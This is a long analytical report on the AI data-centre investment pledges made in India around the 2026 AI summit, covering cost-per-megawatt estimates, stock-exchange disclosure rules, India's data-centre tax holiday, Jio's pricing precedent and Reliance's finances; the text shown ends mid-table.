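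Alternatively, Adani's customers may bring nearly all of the servers, as Google and Microsoft usually do when they rent space. The synopsis at the top of the release includes "servers" in the $150 billion that others are supposed to spend, although the main text has "server manufacturing", meaning factories. Spread over 5 GW, $150 billion is $30 million per megawatt, about what AI servers cost. On this reading, the $250 billion is the full price of 5 GW of working AI data centres, with Adani paying for the buildings and power and its customers paying for the servers.

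The second reading fits the arithmetic better and suits a company whose main business is infrastructure. But it leaves $20 million per megawatt for buildings and power, about twice what they should cost. Substations, transmission lines, batteries and several years of inflation could explain part of the difference, and so could a modest number of Adani's own GPUs. There may also be no detailed budget behind the figure, since the costs of a dozen sites would rarely add up to exactly $100 billion.

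Ambani gave no final capacity, so Reliance's has to be estimated from the $110 billion. At $10 million per megawatt, that would pay for 11 GW of empty buildings. At $40 million per megawatt, it would pay for 2.75 GW with servers, and at Huang's prices, about 2 GW. All of these fit "multi-gigawatt". Reliance is installing Nvidia chips itself, so 2 to 3 GW is the more sensible estimate. The figure would be lower if the money also has to cover solar farms, edge computing or replacements for chips that wear out before 2033.

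The first 120 MW, the only part with a date, would cost about $4.8 billion at $40 million per megawatt. That is a little over 4 percent of the pledge.

### What the statements legally require

Filing a media release with the Indian stock exchanges does not oblige a company to spend the money it pledges, but SEBI's disclosure rules require a listed company's filings to be accurate and not mislead investors. An exchange can ask for an explanation, and the company must report later developments if the matter is material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions.

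These duties require a company to tell the truth about its plan, but they don't stop it from changing the plan. If Adani decided in 2029 to stop at 3 GW, Adani Enterprises might have to announce the change, but nobody could use the release to make it build the other 2 GW. No customer or lender has signed the release. The Adani group made the promise, but only Adani Enterprises filed it, so readers can't tell from the release how much of the $100 billion that company is supposed to provide.

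The headline of Adani's release, "Adani Commits USD 100 Bn", sounds stronger than the pledge itself. In company accounts, "capital commitments" are contracts that a company has already signed for assets it has not yet received. The release mentions no such contracts for the $100 billion.

The label on a filing does not make its contents a firmer commitment. India's exchanges publish releases like Adani's under a general heading that refers to Regulation 30 of SEBI's Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements (LODR), the rule on disclosing material events. Business Standard's *Announcement under Regulation 30 (LODR)* (2026) shows the same heading on a 10 February release about a Reliance subsidiary buying a health food company in Tamil Nadu.

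Reliance appears to have filed nothing about its Rs 10 lakh crore pledge. Reliance Industries' *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements)* (2026), sent to the exchanges on the evening of the speech, only gave notice that executives would attend an investor conference in Mumbai the following week. Reliance Industries' *Press Releases*, on the company's website, lists no release between 16 February and 6 March.

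Reliance did file with the stock exchanges about much smaller matters that month. Three days before the speech, Reliance Industries' *Reliance Consumer Products Partners with Nigeria’s Leading Business TGI Group* (2026) covered a joint venture in consumer goods. Six days after the speech, Reliance Industries' *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2026) reported a change in the ownership of Reliance Enterprise Intelligence, a small AI subsidiary.

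Size cannot explain the difference. Under one of SEBI's tests, an event is material if its value exceeds 2 percent of the company's net worth, and other tests can lower that threshold. Reliance Industries reported a net worth of about Rs 7.95 lakh crore for March 2025, so the threshold was at most about Rs 16,000 crore. Ambani's figure was more than 60 times that, and larger than the company's net worth.

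SEBI also tightened its rules in 2023 to require companies to disclose announcements that their directors and senior managers make through mainstream or social media, if the information is material and the company has not already made it public. A chairman's speech at a televised summit seems close to the kind of announcement SEBI meant to cover. Reliance could argue that a seven-year ambition is not yet an "event", or that the speech was already public, so the missing filing doesn't prove that the company broke the rule.

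More likely, there was no decision to report in a filing. The Nigerian venture had a signed agreement and the AI subsidiary was changing owners, so both involved a legal event. Reliance followed the same practice with AI later in the year, publishing a release on 10 June when it had a partner, Meta, and a site, Jamnagar, for a data centre. The release appears in the later list of Reliance Industries' *Press Releases*.

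The absence of any reported board decision also suggests that neither board had approved the full sum. A company must normally tell the exchanges about a material board decision within 30 minutes of the meeting's end, or within three hours if the meeting ends after trading. If Reliance's directors had approved Rs 10 lakh crore for AI, the company should have filed a disclosure, but none has turned up. Adani Enterprises did file one, but it didn't report a board decision.

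Boards usually approve a site, a phase or an order of chips rather than seven or ten years of spending at once, so the lack of approval for the full amount is not a sign of bad faith. Someone at Reliance must have authorised the money for the first 120 MW, because construction had begun. But directors will have to approve the rest one project at a time, and they can refuse any project without breaking a legally binding promise.

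## Google, Tata and the other named projects

Google and Tata promised much less than Reliance and Adani, but they tied most of their plans to a place, a partner or a customer. So outsiders can check whether Google is building in Visakhapatnam, or whether OpenAI has started using a Tata data centre.

### Google's hub at Visakhapatnam

Google first announced its AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in the east coast state of Andhra Pradesh, on 14 October 2025, at an event in New Delhi that Vaishnaw attended. Google (2025) promised about $15 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030, its largest investment in India so far. Google called the October event a "pre-event" to the summit, which gives the government some justification for counting the money among the summit's pledges.

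The $15 billion covers a data centre campus and a "subsea gateway", where undersea cables come ashore and join India's network. Google also said it would work with local partners on transmission lines, clean power and energy storage, but did not say whether the $15 billion covers that work. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, called the project the largest AI hub Google would invest in outside the United States, Deccan Herald reported.

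Google described the campus only as "gigawatt-scale". If that means exactly 1 GW, the pledge is $15 million per megawatt, which is more than a building alone costs but less than a building full of new AI servers. At roughly $40 million per megawatt for buildings and servers together, $15 billion would pay for about 375 MW. If Google's partners own the buildings and Google buys only the servers, at $30 million per megawatt, it could equip about 500 MW. A full gigawatt of AI computing would therefore probably need more money than Google has pledged, or more time.

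The partners are AdaniConneX and Airtel, one of India's two largest mobile phone companies. Both will build infrastructure for the hub, including the cable gateway, according to IndBiz's *Google, Adani and Airtel join forces* (2025), a page on a government business site. Airtel told the stock exchanges about the project on the day of the announcement. In the part of that filing quoted in TelecomTalk's *Adani, Airtel Partner with Google to Set Up India’s First AI Hub* (2025), Airtel praises the benefits for India but doesn't say how much it will spend. Google's release doesn't show how the megawatts or the money are split among the three companies, so it isn't clear who will own the buildings, or whether Adani's pledge includes some of them.

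Some of the money will not stay in India, since investment there can include a great deal of imported equipment. Google published an estimate, commissioned from the consultancy Access Partnership, that the hub would add at least $15 billion to American GDP over the same five years. That figure matches the size of the investment, but it measures extra business for Google and other American firms, and the American staff and resources that go into the hub.

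Andhra Pradesh offered Google incentives worth Rs 22,000 crore, according to a Deccan Herald headline. That was about $2.5 billion at the exchange rate of the time, or roughly a sixth of the investment. Indian states usually provide such incentives as tax refunds and cheaper land, power and water, and the company receives much of the benefit only as it builds and runs the site. A package structured this way would cost the state little if the project stalled, and would give Google a reason to keep it going. The state wants 6 GW of data centres by 2029, according to IndBiz, and Google's campus would be a large step towards that.

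Another reason Google's plan is firmer than Adani's or Reliance's is that Google doesn't have to find a tenant. It plans to use the campus for its own services and its cloud customers. Google announced on its blog that it has broken ground there with AdaniConneX and Nxtra, Airtel's data centre company. The location, partners and use are therefore fairly settled, but the final size and the pace of spending are not, because Google gave no yearly schedule or minimum.

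### What Google added at the summit

During the week of the summit, Google announced America-India Connect, a set of new cable routes made up of three undersea paths, from India to Singapore, South Africa and Australia, and four fibre-optic routes, according to News On AIR's *Google Announces $15 Billion ‘America-India Connect’ Subsea Cable Initiative* (2026). None of the undersea paths ends in the United States, so traffic bound for America presumably continues over Google's other cables.

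That headline, from India's public broadcaster, is misleading. The text beneath it describes the cables as part of the $15 billion, five-year investment pledged in October. A long undersea cable typically costs a few hundred million dollars, so three might take a tenth of the money, with the rest going to the campus.

The cable landing was not new either. Google had promised in October to bring several international cables ashore at Visakhapatnam, and in February it named their destinations. *Google Unveils America-India Connect Network* (Quigley, 2026), a post on Google's cloud blog, also mentions "new investments" in infrastructure and training. Some of those may be additional to the $15 billion Google had already pledged, but the cable routes only add detail to that pledge.

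### Tata's data centre business

Tata did not say at the summit how much it would invest, but it has published more than Reliance or Adani about how it will pay for its data centres.

The business belongs to Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's IT services company, which has revenue of more than $30 billion a year. Its board approved a data centre subsidiary on 9 October 2025, four months before the summit, and TCS named it HyperVault. The American investment firm TPG then agreed to become a partner. The parts of the plan differ a great deal in how firm they are:

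| Part of the plan | Size or sum | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| TPG's first payment | Rs 199 crore | Paid on 9 March 2026 |
| Share capital from TCS and TPG | Up to Rs 18,000 crore | Signed agreement, paid in stages; the sum is a ceiling |
| First capacity for OpenAI | 100 MW | Announced by both companies; terms not published |
| Further capacity for OpenAI | Up to 1 GW in total | Option |
| Data centre design with AMD | Up to 200 MW | Design on offer; no buyer named |
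| Hyderabad campus | Up to 1 GW and Rs 70,000 crore | Land secured; building depends on demand |

On the day the board met, an analyst from HSBC told K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, that a gigawatt cost almost $20 billion elsewhere in the world. Krithivasan replied that TCS expected to spend about $1 billion for every 150 MW and to reach 1 GW in five to seven years (TCS's *Transcript of the earnings conference call* (2025)). At that rate, 1 GW would cost about $6.7 billion.

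TCS's figure is low because it leaves out the computers. Krithivasan said TCS would provide the "passive components", which are essentially the building, power and cooling, and that clients would "bring in their compute and storage". Under this arrangement, known as colocation, TCS rents out space, whereas Reliance is buying its own chips. If clients filled 1 GW with AI servers at $30 million per megawatt, they would spend $30 billion, more than four times as much as TCS and its partners.

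Krithivasan also said that TCS, which had always avoided owning expensive assets, wanted to enter this business because it expected a shortage of data centres. TCS calculated that India had about 1.2 GW of capacity, that demand could grow almost tenfold in five or six years, and that companies had committed to only 5 or 6 GW. The demand forecast is TCS's own, and the summit pledges have since made the expected shortage look smaller. If Adani and Reliance build even half of what they have described, TCS will face much more competition for tenants than when its board approved the plan.

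### The money from TPG

TCS and TPG signed their agreement on 20 November 2025. They would invest up to Rs 18,000 crore (about $2 billion) in HyperVault "over the next few years", with 51 percent from TCS and 49 percent from TPG, according to TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025). TPG would contribute up to Rs 8,820 crore, and HyperVault would borrow the rest it needs. Neither partner may sell its shares to an outsider for three years.

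This is much stronger evidence than a summit speech. TCS named the parties, the split and the lock-in, and a committee authorised by its board approved the deal. But Rs 18,000 crore is the maximum, and the partners pay in stages under unpublished conditions. The press release headline, "TCS Secures $1Bn Investment from TPG", makes the money sound closer to being paid than it was.

TPG made its first payment, Rs 199.36 crore (about $22 million), on 9 March 2026 for 49 percent of HyperVault, according to TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). This was a little over 2 percent of the most TPG might invest. HyperVault had a net worth of Rs 208 crore at the end of December and no revenue, so the two partners had together put in roughly Rs 408 crore. At TCS's price per megawatt, that money would build about 7 MW without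 borrowing.

A small first payment is normal for a company that hasn't built much yet, since investors don't like to leave money idle. But it meant that a month after the summit, almost all of the promised capital still depended on later decisions.

### OpenAI's 100 megawatts

TCS and OpenAI announced their agreement on 19 February. TCS would first develop 100 MW, "with an option to scale to 1 GW", according to Tata Group (2026). OpenAI was vaguer about the larger number, saying that it would become HyperVault's first customer, starting with 100 MW and "with potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time" (quoted in Outlook Business, *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business*).

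The difference between "option" and "potential" could matter. An option usually gives one side a right that the other must honour, often at an agreed price and before a deadline, whereas potential expansion gives neither side any right. Neither company said who holds the option, when it expires or what it costs. Most likely, OpenAI can ask for more space if it wants it, and pays little or nothing if it doesn't. Under either wording, 900 of the 1,000 MW are optional, so headlines about a 1 GW deal overstate what the companies agreed by a factor of ten.

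Even the first 100 MW is hard to assess. DataCentreNews UK noted that the companies did not disclose financial terms, sites, construction timelines or technology suppliers. The most important missing detail is the length of the lease, because lenders may be wary of a customer as young as OpenAI. At TCS's price, 100 MW would cost about $670 million to build. The servers could cost another $3 billion, and neither company said who would buy them. OpenAI has often used computers owned by other companies, so a third company may have to buy the servers before the site can open.

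TCS's finance chief, Samir Seksaria, told analysts in October 2025 that the first revenue would arrive in 18 to 24 months, or between April and October 2027. He spoke before the OpenAI deal, so the date may have changed. On a July 2026 call with analysts, TCS executives mentioned HyperVault briefly but did not give OpenAI's terms or the amount TCS was spending on data centres. Krithivasan said that HyperVault's partnerships had helped TCS win two "very large IT services deals" in the quarter (TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026)). A data centre that earns only a modest return from rent might therefore still be worth building for TCS if its tenants also buy software services.

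### AMD's 200 megawatts

AMD, the American chip maker, announced its plan with TCS on 16 February. In the announcement's summary, AMD promised Indian businesses access to "a new 200MW deployment" of Helios, its design for a rack of AI servers. But in the main text, AMD (2026) wrote only that the two companies would offer a "blueprint" for AI data centres of up to 200 MW and would work with cloud and AI companies to speed up construction.

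AMD's blueprint is a design that a customer might buy. AMD named no customer, site, date or sum, so the 200 MW belongs at the announcement stage and shouldn't count as planned capacity. It might also overlap with OpenAI's space, because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use several gigawatts of AMD chips worldwide, and some of them could end up in a TCS building.

### The Hyderabad campus

TCS put a figure on its plans in September, when it announced that HyperVault and its partners expected to invest up to Rs 70,000 crore, or $7.4 billion according to *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. TCS also said HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana, for a campus of up to 1 GW.

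The new price of $7.4 million per megawatt is about 11 percent above the figure Krithivasan had given analysts a year earlier, but still typical for a building without servers. The Rs 18,000 crore from TCS and TPG would cover about a quarter of the total cost, so HyperVault would have to borrow most of the rest or bring in more partners.

TCS said it would build in phases "in line with customer demand and technology requirements", and it named no tenant. Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana* (2026) also describes the plan in its headline as an MoU with the state. The land is the most solid part of the plan, because a developer can start building on a site it controls, or sell it. The Rs 70,000 crore is the most that HyperVault and its partners expect to spend if enough customers come.

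Adding TCS's capacity figures together could count the same data halls two or even three times. OpenAI's possible 1 GW, AMD's 200 MW and the 1 GW in Hyderabad total 2.2 GW, but TCS still describes HyperVault as a company building towards "in excess of one gigawatt".

### Microsoft, Amazon and Neysa

The three remaining investors show how little a total reveals about spending on AI.

| Investor | Sum | When announced | For AI |
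|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years | December 2025 | Cloud and AI together, with training and running costs |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, later raised to $48 billion | December 2025; mid-2026 | Only part |
| Blackstone and co-investors, in Neysa | $600 million | Summit week | Nearly all |

Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion pledge before the summit. The pledge came on top of $3 billion it had promised India in January 2025, which probably explains why some lists give "more than $20 billion". Most of the money is for data centres and other cloud infrastructure, but the total also includes training programmes and "ongoing operations". Spending on operations, such as salaries and electricity, doesn't add capacity, and Microsoft gave no breakdown.

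Amazon's $35 billion pledge also predates the summit, and the extra $13 billion came months after it. The pledge covers Amazon's large online shop in India, including its warehouses and delivery vans, and its payments business. Its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services, said in 2023 that it would invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. If that money is part of the $35 billion, and all of the extra $13 billion also goes into data centres, they would receive about $26 billion, a little over half of the total. AI would get less than that, because the same data centres also run ordinary websites and business software. Counting Amazon's full $48 billion as AI investment is therefore a serious mistake, and perhaps the largest one outside the Reliance and Adani figures.

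Neysa is a Mumbai start-up that rents AI computing to businesses, so nearly all of the $600 million in its deal with Blackstone should go to AI. The money was new at the summit. Neysa also planned to borrow another $600 million and install more than 20,000 GPUs. Together, the two sums come to $60,000 per GPU, a believable price for a chip with its share of servers, networking and setup costs. But the loan was only a plan in February, and without it Neysa could afford about half the chips. The deal is much smaller than the others, but its sum, purpose and quantity of equipment are consistent with one another, which no one can show for the $210 billion.

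### The tax holiday to 2047

In the budget of 1 February 2026, two weeks before the summit, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India. They must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the normal way. An Indian company must run the data centre, but it can be a subsidiary of the foreign company.

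The tax holiday removes a risk that mattered mainly for exports. Suppose an American company serves German customers from computers near Mumbai. Without the holiday, Indian tax officers might argue that the computers give the company a taxable presence in India, and tax part of its profit from those customers. India taxes foreign companies at 35 percent, plus surcharges. If the officers attributed $100 million of profit a year to the Indian site, the annual bill would be at least $35 million, and the company might spend years disputing it in court. It could avoid the problem by putting the computers in Singapore.

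Under the new rules India doesn't tax that profit and taxes only the company that runs the data centre. If that company belongs to the same group, it can use a "safe harbour" that Sitharaman also offered, a profit margin of 15 percent of costs that tax officers will accept without argument. A subsidiary that spends $100 million a year running the site would declare a profit of $15 million and, at a rate of about 25 percent, pay about $3.8 million in tax.

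The real saving is less than $35 million because the American parent still owes tax at home, where it might have claimed a credit for some of the tax it paid to India. The parent may value certainty more than the lower rate. The tax holiday is also long enough for a company that builds now to replace its servers three times.

The tax holiday makes India more attractive to companies that want to serve the rest of the world from there than to those that want to serve only Indians. Google should benefit, because it intends the Visakhapatnam campus to meet demand "across India and around the world". OpenAI described its space at TCS as a way to keep data in India and build "long-term domestic capability", so the holiday probably influenced that deal less.

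The tax holiday can't easily explain the large American pledges. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all made theirs before the budget, although they may have lobbied for the change or expected it. The holiday gives them a reason to continue their projects and perhaps add more, and it may have influenced Amazon's extra $13 billion. Reliance and Adani, as Indian companies, get no exemption on their own profits, so they gain only if the holiday brings them foreign tenants.

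## Ambani's promise of cheaper AI and the Jio precedent

Reliance wants Indians to use its computers whether or not foreign tenants come. In his summit speech, Ambani promised Indians that Reliance would "reduce the cost of intelligence as dramatically as we did the cost of data", according to the text FinTech BizNews printed.

Ambani used "data" to mean mobile internet access, which became far cheaper after Jio launched in 2016, and "intelligence" to mean AI. He didn't say how he would measure the cost of AI, which could be the price of a monthly subscription, a single answer or an hour of chip use. He also gave no target price or date. At the annual meeting in June, his son Akash gave a loose deadline, "by the end of this decade", but no price, according to the transcript from Reliance Industries.

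Reliance Industries has since tied the promise to the Rs 10 lakh crore. *Digital Services*, a chapter of its latest annual report, says the money will build data centres that "bring the cost of AI down for every Indian citizen". This assigns the whole sum to data centres, as the company's post on X did in May. An annual report is checked more closely than a social media post, so the chapter makes it more likely that Reliance has narrowed the plan.

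Ambani was promising cheap AI well before the summit. At the 2024 annual meeting he used the slogan "AI Everywhere for Everyone" and offered Jio customers 100 GB of free cloud storage, as the telecoms consultancy Cenerva reported. That year he also said he wanted India to have the world's lowest cost of running AI models. That was a better promise than his 2026 one, because anyone can compare prices between countries.

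### How Jio made mobile data cheap

Jio opened to the public on 5 September 2016. Calls and data were free until the end of the year, and Jio then extended the offer to 31 March 2017. More than 100 million people signed up in under six months.

| When | Price of a gigabyte | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Rs 269 | Average for all Indian networks, from the telecoms regulator |
| September 2016 | About Rs 50 | Price Ambani announced for after the free period |
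| April 2017 | About Rs 11 | Jio plan of Rs 303 for 28 days, with 1 GB a day |
| 2018 | Rs 11.78 | Average for all Indian networks, from the telecoms regulator |
| March 2026 | About Rs 5 | Jio's monthly revenue per customer divided by data use |

The average price fell about 23-fold between 2014 and 2018, which is a reasonable reading of "as dramatically". The 2026 figure is an estimate based on Jio's revenue of Rs 214 a month per customer, according to Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2026* (2026), and average monthly use of 42.3 GB. Ambani quoted 15 cents a gigabyte in 2024, according to a TelecomTalk headline. That was nearly Rs 13 at the time, so he may have had the price of a particular plan in mind.

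Jio could charge so little because most of a mobile network's cost is fixed. The owner pays for radio spectrum, towers and fibre before the first customer arrives, and carrying one more gigabyte then costs almost nothing until the network fills up. Suppose a network costs Rs 30,000 crore a year to own and run. It would break even at Rs 250 per gigabyte with 100 million customers using 1 GB a month each, but at only Rs 6.25 with 400 million customers using 10 GB each. A low price attracts the customers and usage that eventually let the network break even at that price, provided the owner can cover its losses until then.

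Reliance could survive them because its oil refineries and petrochemical plants made large profits, and lenders trusted it. It spent about Rs 1.5 lakh crore (roughly $22 billion at the time) before Jio's launch, and by 2019 Ambani put the total at nearly Rs 3.5 lakh crore. Jio also built only a 4G network, which carried calls as data. Its rivals had older networks to maintain and earned much of their money from calls, which Jio offered for free.

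Many of those rivals did not last. Reliance Communications, run by Ambani's brother Anil, closed its mobile phone business in 2017. Aircel filed for bankruptcy in 2018, Tata handed its consumer mobile business to Airtel for almost nothing, and Vodafone's Indian arm merged with Idea. That left India with three large private networks and a state-owned one. Airtel had accused Jio of predatory pricing, but India's competition regulator dismissed the case in 2017, partly because Jio was too new to dominate the market.

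Jio later raised its tariffs by as much as 40 percent in December 2019, by about 20 percent two years after that, and by 12 to 25 percent in July 2024. Its monthly revenue per customer rose from about Rs 120 in late 2019 to Rs 214. In November 2026 it launched "Happy New Year 2.0" plans with unlimited data from Rs 399 (Moneycontrol Hindi, 2026). The original Happy New Year offer, ten years earlier, was the second half of the free period. Reliance's annual report now lists "irrational price competition" among the threats to Jio.

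Even after the tariff rises, customers pay less per gigabyte than in 2019. Their monthly bills are higher, but they get several times as much data. If AI follows the same course, Indians could pay much less for each AI answer while their phone bills rise.

### Does the same method work for AI?

An AI data centre also has high fixed costs, and an idle server costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. So Reliance would gain, as Jio did, from filling its capacity quickly. But AI uses up capacity much faster. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and once the servers are full, twice as many answers need roughly twice as many chips, unless the chips or the software improve.

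How much this matters depends on what people use AI for. Reliance expects the first 120 MW at Jamnagar to provide the equivalent of more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about one for every 2,600 Jio customers. If each customer asked ten questions a day and each answer took 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models produce), each chip would have to produce about 150 tokens a second on average. A chip running a small model can produce many times that, even allowing for busy evenings, so basic AI chat for every Jio customer looks possible from the first phase alone.

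AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would need 200 times as much output if each customer gave them a daily task of a million tokens. That is around 30,000 tokens a second from each chip, which Reliance couldn't offer to everyone without many more data centres. So Jio's method could work for simple questions but not for the more valuable work that people increasingly want AI to do.

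Cheap electricity lowers the cost of AI computing less than Ambani's speech implied. This estimate again assumes that AI servers cost $30 million per megawatt and last five years, that their buildings cost $10 million per megawatt and last 20, and that power costs Rs 5 a unit. An hour on one H100-equivalent then costs Reliance about Rs 44, before interest, staff and repairs. Only about Rs 3 of that is electricity, so even free power would cut the cost by just 7 percent. Having its own power could still help Reliance open sites sooner, because it would spend less time waiting for a grid connection.

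Servers account for nearly all the rest of the cost, and Reliance has to import the chips for them. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, the publications page of the American research group Epoch AI. Google and Microsoft buy far more chips than Reliance and also design their own, so Reliance is unlikely to pay less than they do. Jio also depended on foreign equipment at first, and later developed its own 5G technology. Ambani told the summit that Reliance would "aspire" to breakthroughs in chip design as well, but that goal won't lower prices this decade.

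Jio also owned its network and could set its own prices, whereas the best AI models belong to other companies. Google decides what Gemini costs and when a free offer ends. Reliance has more freedom with Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download and run, and has formed a joint venture with Meta to sell Llama-based services to Indian businesses. Reliance would pay mainly for computing there, but any competitor can download Llama too.

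Reliance's main advantage is Jio's more than 524 million customers. Jio carries about 60 percent of India's data traffic. It already bills these customers and can promote an AI service to them at almost no extra cost, while a start-up would have to spend heavily on advertising. Many of them would also be satisfied with a small model that answers simple questions well in their own language, and small models need much less computing power.

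Akash Ambani told shareholders that Jio would run AI at the edge of its network so that people with inexpensive devices could use it. Jio already sells a basic smart device for Rs 999, and a phone like that can't run a useful model itself. Edge computing may reduce network traffic, but it could easily make each answer more expensive, because a server in a small town may sit idle most of the night while one at Jamnagar can work for the whole country.

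Reliance can probably afford to sell AI below cost for a while, as it did with data, but it may have less legal freedom to do so. The regulator excused Jio's free period in 2017 because Jio was a newcomer, an argument that would be hard to make now that Jio is India's largest mobile network.

### What Jio has offered so far

The main offer so far is Google's. Since October 2025, Jio has given customers on eligible plans 18 months of Google AI Pro, a subscription to the Gemini models with extra storage. The offer started with young adults and soon expanded to everyone with an unlimited 5G plan. A year later, Jio still included it in a new Rs 450 plan, according to Punjabi Jagran's *Jio ਦਾ ਧਮਾਕੇਦਾਰ 36 ਦਿਨਾਂ ਵਾਲਾ ਪਲਾਨ* (2026). That plan lasts 36 days with 2 GB of data a day, and Jio values the Google subscription at Rs 35,100.

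The valuation is based on Google's list price of Rs 1,950 a month for 18 months. If all 268 million of Jio's 5G customers accepted, the offer would be worth Rs 9.4 lakh crore on paper, almost as much as Reliance's seven-year pledge, but actual spending is far lower. The list price is nine times what the average Jio customer pays for phone service, so few would pay it once the free period ended.

It isn't clear how many people use the offer. Akash Ambani said in June that Google AI Pro was "accessible free of cost" to hundreds of millions of Jio users, while the annual report says that Reliance and Google provided it to "millions". Both can be true, because many people eligible for a free subscription never claim it. Jio and Google have not said who pays for the computing. Google most likely does, since Gemini runs on its machines. Reliance's role would then be mostly to provide the customers,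 whereas in 2016 it gave away service on a network it had built.

At the June meeting Akash Ambani listed Reliance's own services, which he said people could use in 22 Indian languages:

- JioBharatIQ, a general assistant
- AI Vyapar, for small merchants
- JioHealthIQ, for health care
- JioLearnIQ, for students
- JioKrishiIQ, for farmers

Several of these look like renamed versions of products his father had mentioned at the summit four months earlier. Jio also demonstrated an assistant that joins a phone call when someone says "Hey Jio", then transcribes and summarises the conversation or orders food. The assistant was due for release later in 2026. Akash Ambani called the services "affordable for all" but announced no prices.

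Ambani told shareholders that revenue per customer would "grow significantly" as Jio launched bundles with AI, faster 5G and business services. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Jio IPO* (2026) reported that in October, as Jio prepared for its stock market listing, he wanted growth from AI, broadband and premium services, not only from higher tariffs. Jio has good reason to look beyond tariffs, because it warns in its draft prospectus that customers may resist further rises, according to the investment site Multibagg. Jio wants AI to bring in more money from each customer, and it can make AI cheaper at the same time only if people use a great deal of it.

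### The government's price for an hour on a chip

Start-ups and researchers can already rent chips cheaply through the IndiaAI Mission. Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved users. Officials put the average price across the pool of some 38,000 chips at about Rs 65 (70 cents) an hour per chip after the subsidy. Renting an H100 on the open market typically cost two to three dollars an hour in 2025, although the government's pool also includes cheaper chips.

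Reliance has published no hourly price to compare with this. By the estimate above, its cost is Rs 44 an hour, so it could match the government's price without a subsidy only if customers used the chips about two-thirds of the time. If they used them half the time, each hour sold would cost Reliance almost Rs 90.

The subsidy also shows why cheap AI is harder to sustain than cheap data. If users pay 60 percent of the full price, the government pays about Rs 43 for each hour a chip is used. Running all 38,000 chips day and night would cost it around Rs 1,400 crore a year and use up the mission's computing budget of Rs 4,563 crore in a little over three years. The bill grows with every hour of use, whereas Jio's free customers in 2016 were mostly using a network that Reliance had already paid for.

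### Prices are falling everywhere

AI is already getting cheaper much faster than Indian mobile data ever did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

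If the price of AI fell 13-fold a year, it would match the 23-fold fall in Indian data prices in about 15 months. The decline slows as a given level of performance gets older, and Roodman and Bye found that after two years the rate was 4.7-fold a year. Even at that rate, the price would fall 23-fold in two years. Reliance could therefore keep Ambani's promise, read literally, well before 2030 just by passing on other companies' progress.

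A test score is a poor substitute for finished work, which may need several attempts and a person to check the result. AI companies may also be selling below cost, as Jio once did, in which case some of the fall in prices will not last. Estimates of the rate also vary between studies. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, puts it at between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The paper also reports that the cost of running the tests with the newest models had stayed flat or risen, because those models are larger and do more computing for each question. AI customers, like Jio's, can therefore pay less for each unit and still have a bigger bill.

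Free subscriptions in India are not clear evidence of a Jio effect either. Airtel began giving its customers a year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service, in July 2025, three months before Jio's Google offer. That November, OpenAI made its cheapest paid plan free for a year in India. The AI companies want to reach India's enormous population of internet users. Jio deserves some credit for the size of that population because it made data cheap, which may already have done more for access to AI than its data centres will.

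### How to tell whether Jio made AI cheaper

The way to measure Jio's effect on AI prices is to compare prices in India with those elsewhere. AI companies mostly charge software developers the same rate in every country, so that rate can serve as a world price. Someone could take a fixed set of tasks, such as answering farmers' questions in Hindi and Tamil to a given standard of accuracy, and record the lowest price in India and elsewhere every few months. If Jio's price stayed well below the world price without government money or a foreign partner's free offer, Jio would very likely be the cause of the difference.

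A reaction from rivals would be further evidence of Jio's effect on prices. After 2016, Jio forced Airtel and its other rivals to cut their data prices in India. If Google or OpenAI cut prices in India but not in Indonesia or Brazil soon after Jio launched a paid service, Jio would probably be the reason. An equal cut in all three countries would look like part of the worldwide trend.

The low price would also have to last after the promotion ended. The earliest free Google subscriptions run out in spring 2027, and Jio will then have to extend the offer, replace Gemini with its own product, or have its customers start paying.

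## Whether Reliance and Adani can pay

Reliance could fund a large part of its Rs 10 lakh crore pledge from its own businesses over seven years. To fund all of it, the company would probably have to borrow more than its finance chief now considers comfortable. Adani Enterprises couldn't raise $100 billion from its own businesses and very likely doesn't mean to. Most of that money would have to come from lenders and partners.

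### Reliance's cash and debt

EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is a common measure of what a company can afford, because it is roughly the cash its businesses produce. Outlook Business reported that Reliance's EBITDA was Rs 2.08 lakh crore in FY26, including a one-off gain of Rs 8,924 crore from selling shares.

The full-year figures below come mainly from the April results release by Reliance Industries (2026). The half-year figures, which are partly estimates, rely on the company's July call with analysts and on AlphaSense's *Reliance Industries Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call. On the October call, managers described capital expenditure as broadly flat.

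| Rs lakh crore | FY26 | First half of FY27 |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 2.08 | About 1.17 |
| Net profit | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Capital expenditure, all businesses | 1.44 | About 0.78 |
| Net debt | 1.25 (March) | About 1.23 (June) |
| The AI pledge at an even pace | 1.43 | 0.71 |

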